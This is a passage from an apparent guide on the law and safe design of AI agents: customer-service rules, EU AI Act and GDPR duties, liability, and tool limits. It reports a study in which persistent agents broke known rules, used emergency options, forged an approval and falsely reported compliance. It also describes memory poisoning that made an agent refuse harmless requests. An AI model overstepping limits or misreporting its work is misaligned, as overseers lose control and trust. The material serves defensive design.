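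*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes the scope of New York City's proposed rule and the fines. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that the rule covers phone menus and requires disclosure at the start of the contact.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Over $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Any company doing business in the city |
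| Disclosure | When people are likely to mistake the chatbot for a human | Always, at the start |
| Reaching a person | A good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | The option of a person, and help in a "reasonable and timely manner" |
| Quality of the automated help | No rule | No repeated useless menus, and no irrelevant or incorrect replies |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |

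The rule on quality could matter most to companies that use AI agents, because a company in New York might break it when its agent gives wrong information. The failures measured by the reliability scores above would then lead to fines, whereas California's law penalizes only the failure to provide a person. If a prosecutor counted each of 100 failures as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $995,000 in California and about $345,000 in New York.

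WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 17 November, two days before the scheduled public hearing. The city's consumer commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then get time to adapt. Until the city adopts a final text, companies can prepare by making the option to reach a person easy to find, which California already requires of large companies.

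### How many people the transfers need

A promise of 15 minutes is really a promise about staffing. Suppose the telecom company receives 240 transfer requests an hour, and each takes a person 10 minutes:

240 × 10 = 2,400 minutes of work an hour
2,400 ÷ 60 = 40 people

Forty is the minimum, and it would be enough only if all of them were busy every minute. In practice requests arrive unevenly, so a queue forms whenever several customers come at once, and a team with no spare time never clears it. Call centres estimate the wait with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, and that nobody hangs up.

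| People answering | Average wait | Customers who wait over 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |
| 41 | About 8 minutes | 18% |
| 42 | About 3½ minutes | 3% |
| 45 | About 40 seconds | Almost none |

A few extra people make a large difference, but staff take breaks, attend training and fall ill. If each person is available for 70% of their paid hours, the company has to schedule about 65 people to have 45 answering.

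The formula also assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate, and a company that relies on an agent is most at risk when they don't. If the agent starts misreading bills, many customers may ask for a person within the same hour. Forty-five people can handle 270 requests an hour. If 360 arrive, 90 customers will be waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes. Once requests fall back to 240 an hour, the team will need three more hours to clear the queue.

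Callbacks and appointments are the best protection against such peaks, because they move work into quieter hours. The company can also train other employees to help in an emergency. It shouldn't make the button harder to find, because unhappy customers will then file complaints instead of waiting in the queue.

### What the person needs to know

A handoff transfers the customer and the history of the case. If the notes are poor, the customer has to explain everything again, and the case takes 20 minutes instead of 10. If this happens in every case, the minimum staff doubles from 40 to 80.

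The table continues the invented case from 02:40, at the point where the customer writes again about April's bill.

| What the agent passes on | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Customer logged in with her password at 09:12 |
| Request, in her own words | "You've charged me twice again" |
| Billing record | Two charges of €38 in each month, one for each of two phone lines |
| Actions so far | €38 refund in March, confirmed by the payment system |
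| What the agent told her | That March's second charge was a mistake |
| Reason for the transfer | Same complaint for the second time |
| How to reach her | By phone after 17:00 |

The bill and refund entries should come directly from the company's systems, not from the agent's summary. A person who saw only the agent's note would probably refund April as well, but the billing record shows the two lines.

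The handover record should include what the agent told the customer. As in *Moffatt*, the company may have to honour a wrong answer, and the employee taking over can't decide whether it must without knowing what the answer was. The employee also needs the authority to reverse the agent's actions. If the agent can refund €50 and the employee can't, the transfer only delays the decision.

The agent should offer a transfer before the customer demands one. Useful triggers include a second contact about the same problem, two failed attempts to use a tool, and a request that the policy doesn't clearly cover. The agent's confidence estimate can be an extra signal. Rabanser and colleagues found that on the airline tasks, recent models had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures. The estimate shouldn't be the only signal, because an agent that has misread a bill may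 still report high confidence.

### Cases that should skip the agent

Some requests should go to a person immediately, whatever the agent's success rate:

- **Emergencies.** The customer may have minutes, so the first reply should give the emergency number and alert someone on duty.
- **Fraud.** A thief who has stolen a customer's login can also talk to the agent. Software can freeze the account at once, since staff can reverse that, but a person should decide who the real customer is.
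- **Bereavement.** A relative often has no password and needs several changes that the agent's normal checks would block. Moffatt's case began with a death, and the airline's special fare for it was exactly the kind of exception that the chatbot got wrong.
- **Vulnerable customers.** Someone who is confused, in debt or dependent on a phone line for medical equipment may accept a harmful change because the agent offered it politely.

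A filter separate from the agent should check every message, not just the first, for cases that need to be transferred to a person. Sierra describes a customer who mentions a medical emergency halfway through a conversation about something else. The strongest models searched for new instructions when the situation changed, but weaker ones kept to their original plan. With a separate filter, the transfer doesn't depend on how strong the company's model is.

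These cases also need a person available at night, when California's law doesn't require one. A company with few such cases can keep one employee on call or pay an outside service to answer. The filter should transfer uncertain cases to a person. It will sometimes transfer a message like "my phone died" by mistake, which takes about ten minutes of someone's time.

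## Legal duties common to all three uses

The right to reach a person covers customer service, and the consent rules for messages cover marketing. Other laws apply to an AI agent whatever its job, because they depend on whose data it uses and what it decides about them. A deployer can take the questions in this order:

1. Does the law ban the use?
2. If not, does the law treat it as high-risk?
3. Does the agent decide anything important about a person?
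4. What must the deployer tell people?
5. What must it record?
6. Who is liable if the agent causes harm?

The first question is whether the use is banned, because a ban makes the other questions pointless. Questions 2 and 3 need separate answers because in Europe they come from different laws, so an agent that isn't high-risk can still make decisions that data protection law restricts.

### The AI Act and its new dates

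The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for a list of high-risk ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. A "provider" under the Act is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents, but that an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system.

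In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

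| Part of the Act | Applies from | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most bans (Article 5) and staff training (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Disclosure (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| New bans on AI-made child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 | 2 December 2027 | Delayed |
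| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed |

The EU also softened the training duty. Deployers must now help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A city could therefore start using a camera agent in 2027 and avoid these duties for more than two years. The city would be unwise to rely on this, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a regulator might treat that as a significant change.

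### Which uses are banned or high-risk

Besides the bans on biometric surveillance and crime prediction, Article 5 contains two that matter to companies that sell things. One prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, and the other prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A false "last day of the sale" is therefore a matter for consumer law, but an agent that targets people in debt and pushes them into loans they can't repay could violate Article 5. Fines for banned uses reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

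The high-risk list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit scores, public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. A system on the list is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses their data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or movements.

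### What deployers of high-risk systems will have to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The main ones are:

- to follow the provider's instructions for use
- to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- to make sure that the data it feeds into the system is relevant and representative
- to monitor the system, and to suspend it and tell the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
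- to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- to tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these are duties of care. The deployer has to have monitoring in place but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The duty to suspend is stricter because it starts as soon as the deployer has reason to think there may be a risk.

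Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use, including at night if it runs continuously. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't require them to approve every action. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric traits, two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

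Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and to send the results to the national authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to set credit scores or life and health insurance prices.

### Personal data and automated decisions

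The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act's delays don't affect it. GDPR duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is normally the deployer.

A controller needs one of six lawful bases for using personal data. The telecom company can rely on its contract with a customer to look up her bill. The retailer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in analysing purchases, as long as its customers' interests don't outweigh its own. Public bodies usually must be carrying out a task set out in law. A separate directive with similar principles covers police work against crime.

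Having a lawful basis doesn't permit every use of personal data. *Purpose limitation* bars a telecom company that collected call records for billing from using them for an incompatible purpose, such as guessing which customers are about to divorce. *Data minimisation* limits the company to the data a task needs. An agent that loads a customer's full history to answer a question about opening hours breaks this rule even if no harm results.

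Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. EU regulators give cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the controller must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

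A deployer can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve", because the regulators' guidelines require a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as a decision if staff almost always follow it.

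In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The change is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the Parliament's camps as still far apart. Deployers should plan around the existing text.

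The UK has already loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, companies there can make significant automated decisions on most lawful bases if they tell people and offer human review. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health records.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. It always requires one for large-scale monitoring of public places, large-scale use of sensitive data, and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. If a high risk remains after the planned safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts.

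### What to disclose and what to record

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the provider of an agent that talks to people must design it to tell them, by the first contact, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A telecom company that builds its own agent is the provider and has this duty. If it buys the agent, the vendor has the duty, but the company should still check that any changes it makes to the chat window don't remove or hide the notice.

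Providers must also mark AI-generated text, sound and images so that software can identify them as AI-generated. Deployers must label deepfakes. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic images of existing objects as well as people, so it may include a retailer's AI-generated photograph of a coat that it really sells. Labelling such images is the safe choice until a court or regulator settles the question.

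Under the GDPR, people can ask what data a company holds about them and, for automated decisions covered by Article 22, how the system reached the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision using a high-risk system. To answer these requests, the deployer needs a record of the data the agent read, the tools it used, the results they returned, and the version of the model and instructions in use at the time. It can't rely on asking the agent for its reasons because, as Reed and colleagues note, a model's plausible account of its reasoning may not be true.

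A city can usually keep logs for six months and still delete camera footage within days. For example, it can log that the agent examined clip 4,471 and raised no alert, then delete the clip.

Reed and colleagues also point out that companies have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because close monitoring produces evidence of their own failures, while a company that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators could counter this by treating missing logs as a breach in themselves, as Article 26 will do for high-risk systems.

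### Where agents fit these rules badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when someone deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at The Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A risk assessment based on its performance at Anthropic would have missed most of these problems.

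The telecom company's agent can become subject to additional legal rules without anyone at the company choosing this and without any change to its software. Suppose a customer asks to pay a €300 bill in six instalments, and nobody has told the agent how to handle such requests. It looks up her payment history, finds two late payments and refuses. The agent has arguably evaluated her creditworthiness, which is on the high-risk list. It has also used billing data for a new purpose and perhaps made a decision covered by Article 22.

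According to Reed and colleagues, the underlying problem is that people set the goal but the agent chooses the means. Data protection law assumes that the controller knows the means in advance. A purpose such as "helping customers" covers everything an agent might do but is too vague to limit it, while a narrow purpose will often no longer describe what the agent does by the second week.

It can also be hard to tell which of an agent's steps is the decision. In a chain of twenty steps, the agent may settle the outcome at the fourth by choosing which records to read, while a person approves only the twentieth. That approval then satisfies the wording of Article 22 but gives the customer little protection.

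Changing an agent's instructions can change the deployer's legal role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's testing and documentation duties. A city could do this by adding one sentence about suspects to the agent's prompt. The original vendor would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Deployers should check for that clause before they sign a contract.

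Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They wrote before the July amendments, but the requirements they rely on remain. They advise starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The telecom company's list would show that its agent can read payment histories. The company could then remove that access or send every instalment request to a person.

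### The three invented deployments

The table assumes that all three deployers operate in the EU.

| Question | City cameras | Clothing retailer | Telecom support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned? | Yes, if it matches faces live for the police outside the narrow exceptions; no, if it looks for a yellow coat | No, unless it manipulates or exploits vulnerable people and causes serious harm | No |
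| High-risk? | Yes: it profiles wanted people for the police and affects where they send officers | No: ordinary advertising isn't on the list | No, unless it judges creditworthiness |
| Important decisions? | An officer decides, but an alert that officers always follow may count | Rarely; a price so high that it shuts someone out might count | Yes, if it cancels a line; a €38 refund probably doesn't count |
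| Disclosure | Public notice of the monitoring, with limits for police investigations | AI notice in any conversation; labels on realistic images | AI notice at first contact |
| Impact assessment | Required, with a fundamental rights assessment from December 2027 | Almost certainly required: it profiles 200,000 people | Probably required, because it handles many customers' records and can make significant decisions |

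These answers depend on details that a deployer can change. The telecom company's legal position would be much simpler if its agent could prepare a cancellation but not complete it.

### An impact assessment for the city

A useful assessment can end in "no" or "not yet". The invented example below combines the data protection assessment with the questions in Article 27. It applies the rates from the earlier camera example to a smaller system of 600 cameras.

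| Heading | Main entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Alert the control room to visible firearms and dangerous crowding; any other search needs a new assessment |
| Legal basis | The state's police law, once lawyers confirm that it covers automated analysis |
| People affected | Everyone who passes a camera, including children, protesters and patients on their way to a clinic; nobody can opt out |
| Data | Video only; no face matching, social media posts or descriptions of wanted people, because the purpose doesn't need them |
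| Frequency | Day and night, about 864,000 clips a day |
| Alternatives | More staff watching the ten streets with the most shootings |
| Main risks | About 864 false alerts a day against three real events; armed stops of innocent people; people staying away from demonstrations |
| Safeguards | A second camera angle or an officer's own view before any stop; deletion of clips without an alert after three days |
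| Oversight | An operator who can switch the agent off; at five minutes per alert, the city would need three on duty at all times |
| If harm occurs | A complaints office open to anyone stopped, access to the relevant logs, and suspension of the agent while the city investigates |
| Result | No citywide launch; a 60-day trial on 20 cameras, with no alerts sent to patrols |

The city has one operator on duty at night, but 36 alerts an hour would need three. On 20 cameras, the agent would produce about 29 false alerts a day, which one person can check. Only about six real events would occur during the trial, so the city would have to stage more.

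Dropping the social media posts and the wanted people removes most of the profiling. The system would probably remain high-risk in a full launch, because its alerts would influence where police go first. The city should repeat the assessment if it adds a tool or changes the model.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the duties depend on the state. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. By 1 January 2027, these businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

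The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A use falls outside them if a person understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision. The telecom agent's refusal of an instalment plan might count as one, because the definition of financial services includes such plans. The retailer may need a separate risk assessment if it shares customer data for targeted advertising. The state's privacy law covers businesses, so the city's cameras fall outside these rules.

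Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk AI. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

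The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that have such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a statute that does, so a company would be unwise to ignore California's deadline in the hope of a federal override.

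### Official guidance for agents

Regulators have begun to publish guidance specifically on AI agents, but little of it is binding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework in January 2026. Under it, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make named people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information they need to act responsibly. In practice, this means restricting the agent's tools and data and deciding in advance which actions, especially irreversible ones, need a person's approval.

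The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agents in the same month. The report presents early thinking rather than formal guidance, but the Office is firm that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The Office also warns against defining purposes too broadly and giving an agent access to data just in case it is useful.

Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act, had issued no guidance on agents. Singapore's framework is therefore a reasonable starting point even for European deployers, because its advice to limit agents' tools and data also helps them comply with the GDPR's rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation.

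### Who is liable

Three companies usually stand behind an agent, and each controls something different.

| Company | What it controls | Main legal exposure in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Training and testing of the model | AI Act duties for general-purpose models; product liability if the model is a defective component |
| Product vendor | Tools, default limits, logs | AI Act provider duties; product liability; GDPR duties when it handles data for the deployer |
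| Deployer | Purpose, data, permissions, staff | GDPR duties as controller; contract and consumer law; AI Act deployer duties |

People affected by an agent will usually turn to the deployer, because that is the company they know. The deployer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, as Air Canada found. Reed and colleagues reach the same conclusion for data protection, arguing that a controller that chooses to use an agent has chosen the means of processing and is therefore responsible for the results. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence.

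A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The damage must be an injury, harm to property, or loss of private data. A customer hurt because a faulty agent disconnected her medical alarm could claim under the directive. A customer who was overcharged, or someone police wrongly stopped, would need another claim, for example under contract, data protection or national negligence law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

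Vendors can be liable directly in the United States too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue the maker of a hiring tool on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funds, argue that putting the whole burden on the deployer is unfair and ineffective. Knowledge is split between the companies, and some risks appear only when someone combines the parts, so nobody knows about them beforehand. They suggest keeping the deployer primarily responsible while giving the other companies duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft would have an interest in how such duties are defined, but this proposal would increase suppliers' responsibility.

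Until the law changes, how much a deployer can recover from its vendor depends on their contract. Suppose the telecom company pays its vendor €120,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the agent wrongly pays out €20,000 a day, as in the earlier example, the losses reach the limit after six days. The deployer should try to negotiate a higher limit for errors the vendor causes. It should also ask for a list of known failures, its own copy of the logs, and notice before the model changes.

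### When the named overseer takes the blame

Both the AI Act and Singapore's framework call for identifiable people to be in charge of oversight. Critics say this can turn those people into scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

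The best-known example is from 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Crash investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

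The city's night operator could end up in a similar position. On an eight-hour shift she would receive about 289 alerts from the full network, only one of them real. If she dismissed the real one after a hurried 30-second check, the log would show her name beside the mistake, but not the names of the people who set the threshold and the staffing level. Reed and colleagues cite the view that accountability makes sense only if someone has both the knowledge and the ability to control the outcome, and she would have little of either.

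Defenders of naming individual overseers have good legal support in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A city that assigns one overseer to do the work of three has broken that duty, and the log that names her is evidence against the city. This argument is weaker in practice, because the Act doesn't stop the city from dismissing her or a prosecutor from charging her under another law.

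Naming someone also has practical benefits. If no specific person is responsible for stopping an agent overnight, each employee may assume that a colleague will do it, and a person harmed by the agent has no one to call. Removing the name would protect the operator but leave the public worse off.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the organisation makes different people responsible for different things. British financial regulation offers a model, assigning each area of a bank's business to a senior manager who is personally liable for a breach there only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For the cameras, that person should be the official who controls the budget, the alert threshold and the number of operators. The operator should answer only for whether she followed the procedure, and only while the number of alerts stays within what the city's own assessment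 said one person could check. When alerts exceed that number, she should be able to switch the agent off without permission, and she should not be punished if the alarm turns out to be false.

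## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

The city's night operator would be better off if the agent she watched could do less harm. Deployers usually try to limit harm by writing rules into the agent's instructions or the internal documents it consults. These rules help, but an agent with a task to finish often breaks them, even right after reading them.

### Rules that agents read and then broke

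A continuous agent is useful partly because its instructions or training keep it working until a task is complete. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this persistence affects rule-following. Its seven fictional organisations include a retailer, a payments company and a regional health system, and each has a staff directory, internal documents and working software. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary job and leaves. The agent can complete the job only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. Nobody who could waive the rule is available, and the agent has no way to ask, much like the situation at the telecom company at 02:40.

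The researchers put the same rule either only in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's request. The agents attempted every task with and without persistence. Persistence meant standing instructions to finish, a sentence in the request saying the same, and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work if it stopped early. Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs, and software then checked the records for whether the agent had broken the rule.

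| Where the rule appeared | Runs that broke it, without persistence | With persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had generally noticed the rule before breaking it. In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the software had displayed the rule before the agent first used a work tool. Another language model examined a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 such cases, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common reason the agents gave for going ahead was the user's goal. Lee and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to what the user tells them than to what they find in a document.

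Rates varied widely between models around these averages. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Six models were above 70% and the other six were below 15%. In a control version with no rule, GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3% of runs, more often than any other model, so its low rate was not due to inaction.

Many agents also misreported what they had done. In 60 of the 178 sampled violations that occurred only with persistence, the agent's final report falsely claimed that it had complied. In another 51, the report omitted the action or described it without calling it a violation. One model recorded an approval that the finance chief had never given, submitted an unsigned return to a regulator, and reported the approval as fact. A manager who read only the final reports would have learned of 67 of the 178 violations.

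These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because every scenario forced a choice between finishing the job and following the rule. The researchers used a single runtime, ran each task once per condition, and tested no proprietary models such as Claude or GPT-6. They also used prompts to make the agents persistent, so models trained to work for long periods may behave differently. Still, the problem is probably not confined to open models. Lee and colleagues cite an August 2026 OpenAI incident report describing agents that were trained to be persistent and increasingly resorted to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve.

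### Building the rule into the tool

The simplest response is to copy important rules from the handbook into the agent's instructions. Suppose the telecom company's agent gets 20 requests a day that it can meet only by breaking a rule. At the study's average rates with persistence, it would break a rule about nine times a day if the rules were in a document and fewer than two times if they were in the request. Choosing a better model could help even more, but the vendor may later replace that model. A limit in the payment software stays in place whichever model the company uses.

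Lee and colleagues did not test tools that refuse every forbidden action, so we can't tell from their study how much such tools would help. But the way agents broke the rules suggests that they would. In 63 of the 178 sampled violations, the agent used an exception option, a command meant for emergencies, when the conditions set out in the internal documents did not apply. Each of these commands required a reason, and the agents supplied one. In one run, the software rejected an agent's attempt to sign as a colleague, and the agent then released the orders through the emergency option. In about a fifth of the violations, the agent had assumed that the tool would block anything improper, and a company can build tools that do.

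If a rule matters, the tool should enforce it, as Cao's comparison of airline and retail policies also suggested. Any emergency option should require a person's own login. A limit also has to cover every way of getting the same result. If the refund tool stops at €50 but another tool grants unlimited goodwill credits, a persistent agent may well use the second tool. The agent also should not be able to change the settings behind a limit. One agent in the study needed a code owner to approve a change. A colleague who wasn't an owner had already approved it, so the agent used an emergency option to make that colleague a temporary owner.

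Fixed limits make the company less flexible. If a storm leaves a customer without service for a week, an experienced employee might give her €80 on the spot. The agent has to stop at €50, so she has to wait until morning for the rest unless someone on call approves it. The company can check whether a limit is too strict by counting how often staff approve the requests it stops. If they approve nine out of ten without changes, the limit should probably be higher.

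Software can enforce a rule that depends on facts in the company's records, such as an amount, a date or a supervisor's signature. It can't reliably enforce "don't take advantage of a confused customer" or "make an exception for real hardship", because someone has to judge what those words mean in each case. Software may still be able to enforce part of such a rule. For example, it could delay every contract extension by 24 hours and let the customer cancel in the meantime, without judging whether she understood the offer. The rest has to stay in the agent's instructions, and people have to check how the agent applies it.

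### Setting the limits

Each agent needs its own identity because all its permissions depend on that identity. If the support agent logs in with an employee's account, it can do everything that employee can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. Separate accounts also let the company switch off one agent without stopping the others. Any tool an agent uses should take the agent's identity from the login and ignore any name the agent types.

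The agent should have access to as little data as its task allows. When a customer logs in, the runtime can pass her account number to the lookup tool, which blocks access to any other account. If a message persuaded the agent to look up a stranger's bill, the lookup would fail. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to respect privacy, and it causes little inconvenience because a support agent rarely needs two customers' records at once.

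A new agent should start with read-only access. For a few weeks it can propose refunds and tariff changes for staff to carry out, and the company can then let it make changes itself, adding one type at a time. The agent should also have to retrieve the current record just before each change, and the tool it uses can reject the change if it hasn't. This would stop an agent that failed to find a booking from carrying on as if it had found one.

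Spending caps have to cover totals as well as single payments. In the earlier example, the telecom company lost €20,000 a day despite the €50 limit because the agent made 400 payments. If normal refunds are about €1,200 a day, a daily cap of €2,000 would cut that loss by 90%. A monthly cap per customer prevents the agent from splitting one large refund into several small ones. Caps on volume work the same way for messages, record lookups and account changes.

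When there are several ways to help a customer, the agent should have access only to the one the company can most easily undo. It can suspend a phone line instead of cancelling it, or credit the next bill instead of sending money to a bank account. If an action is hard to undo, a delay gives someone time to notice a mistake. Cancelling a line after seven days, and texting the customer on the first day, is much safer than cancelling it immediately.

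The agent's tools use credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give access to other systems. Credentials should expire within minutes or hours, so that a stolen one soon stops working. They should be stored in the runtime, not in the text the model reads, because the model can include anything from that text in a reply.

Finally, the agent's stored notes need to expire, for example after 90 days, so that the agent has to check the billing system again instead of relying on what it once wrote. Expiry alone would not have helped the customer with two phone lines, who wrote back the following month. The company should therefore also limit notes to facts that the agent can check, such as "Refunded €38 on 5 March", and exclude conclusions such as "duplicate charge", which was wrong in that customer's case.

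The table applies these limits to the invented support desk.

| Action | Limit built into the tool | Who approves anything beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a bill | Only the account of the customer who logged in | Nobody; a person handles the case |
| Refund | Credit on the next bill; €50 per customer per month, €2,000 a day in total | Supervisor |
| Change a tariff | Current tariffs only; once a month; reversible for 14 days | Support employee |
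| Cancel a line | Agent prepares the request but can't complete it | Support employee, who confirms the number with the customer |
| Change the email address or phone number used for login | No access | Identity team |
| Send a reply | Only to the address already on the account; five a day per customer | Support employee |
| Store a note | Facts with a record number; expires after 90 days | Team leader |
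| Change its own instructions or limits | No access | Two named managers |

The numbers are examples, and a company should set its own using a few months of past cases. It should also keep the last column short, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them.

### Strangers' messages and corrupted memory

The harms discussed so far were unintended, but some of the strangers whose messages the agent reads may want to misuse it. They can do this through prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Someone who controls part of that material can therefore influence what the agent does.

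Stored memory can make the effect last. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a false policy in the memory of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs continuously, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, warn that corrupted memory can keep influencing an agent long after the original source has gone. Deleting a malicious email is not enough, because the note the agent made from it remains. If many people share an agent, the effect can also spread from one user to another (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*). The telecom company should keep each customer's notes separate, so that text from one customer never affects another's case.

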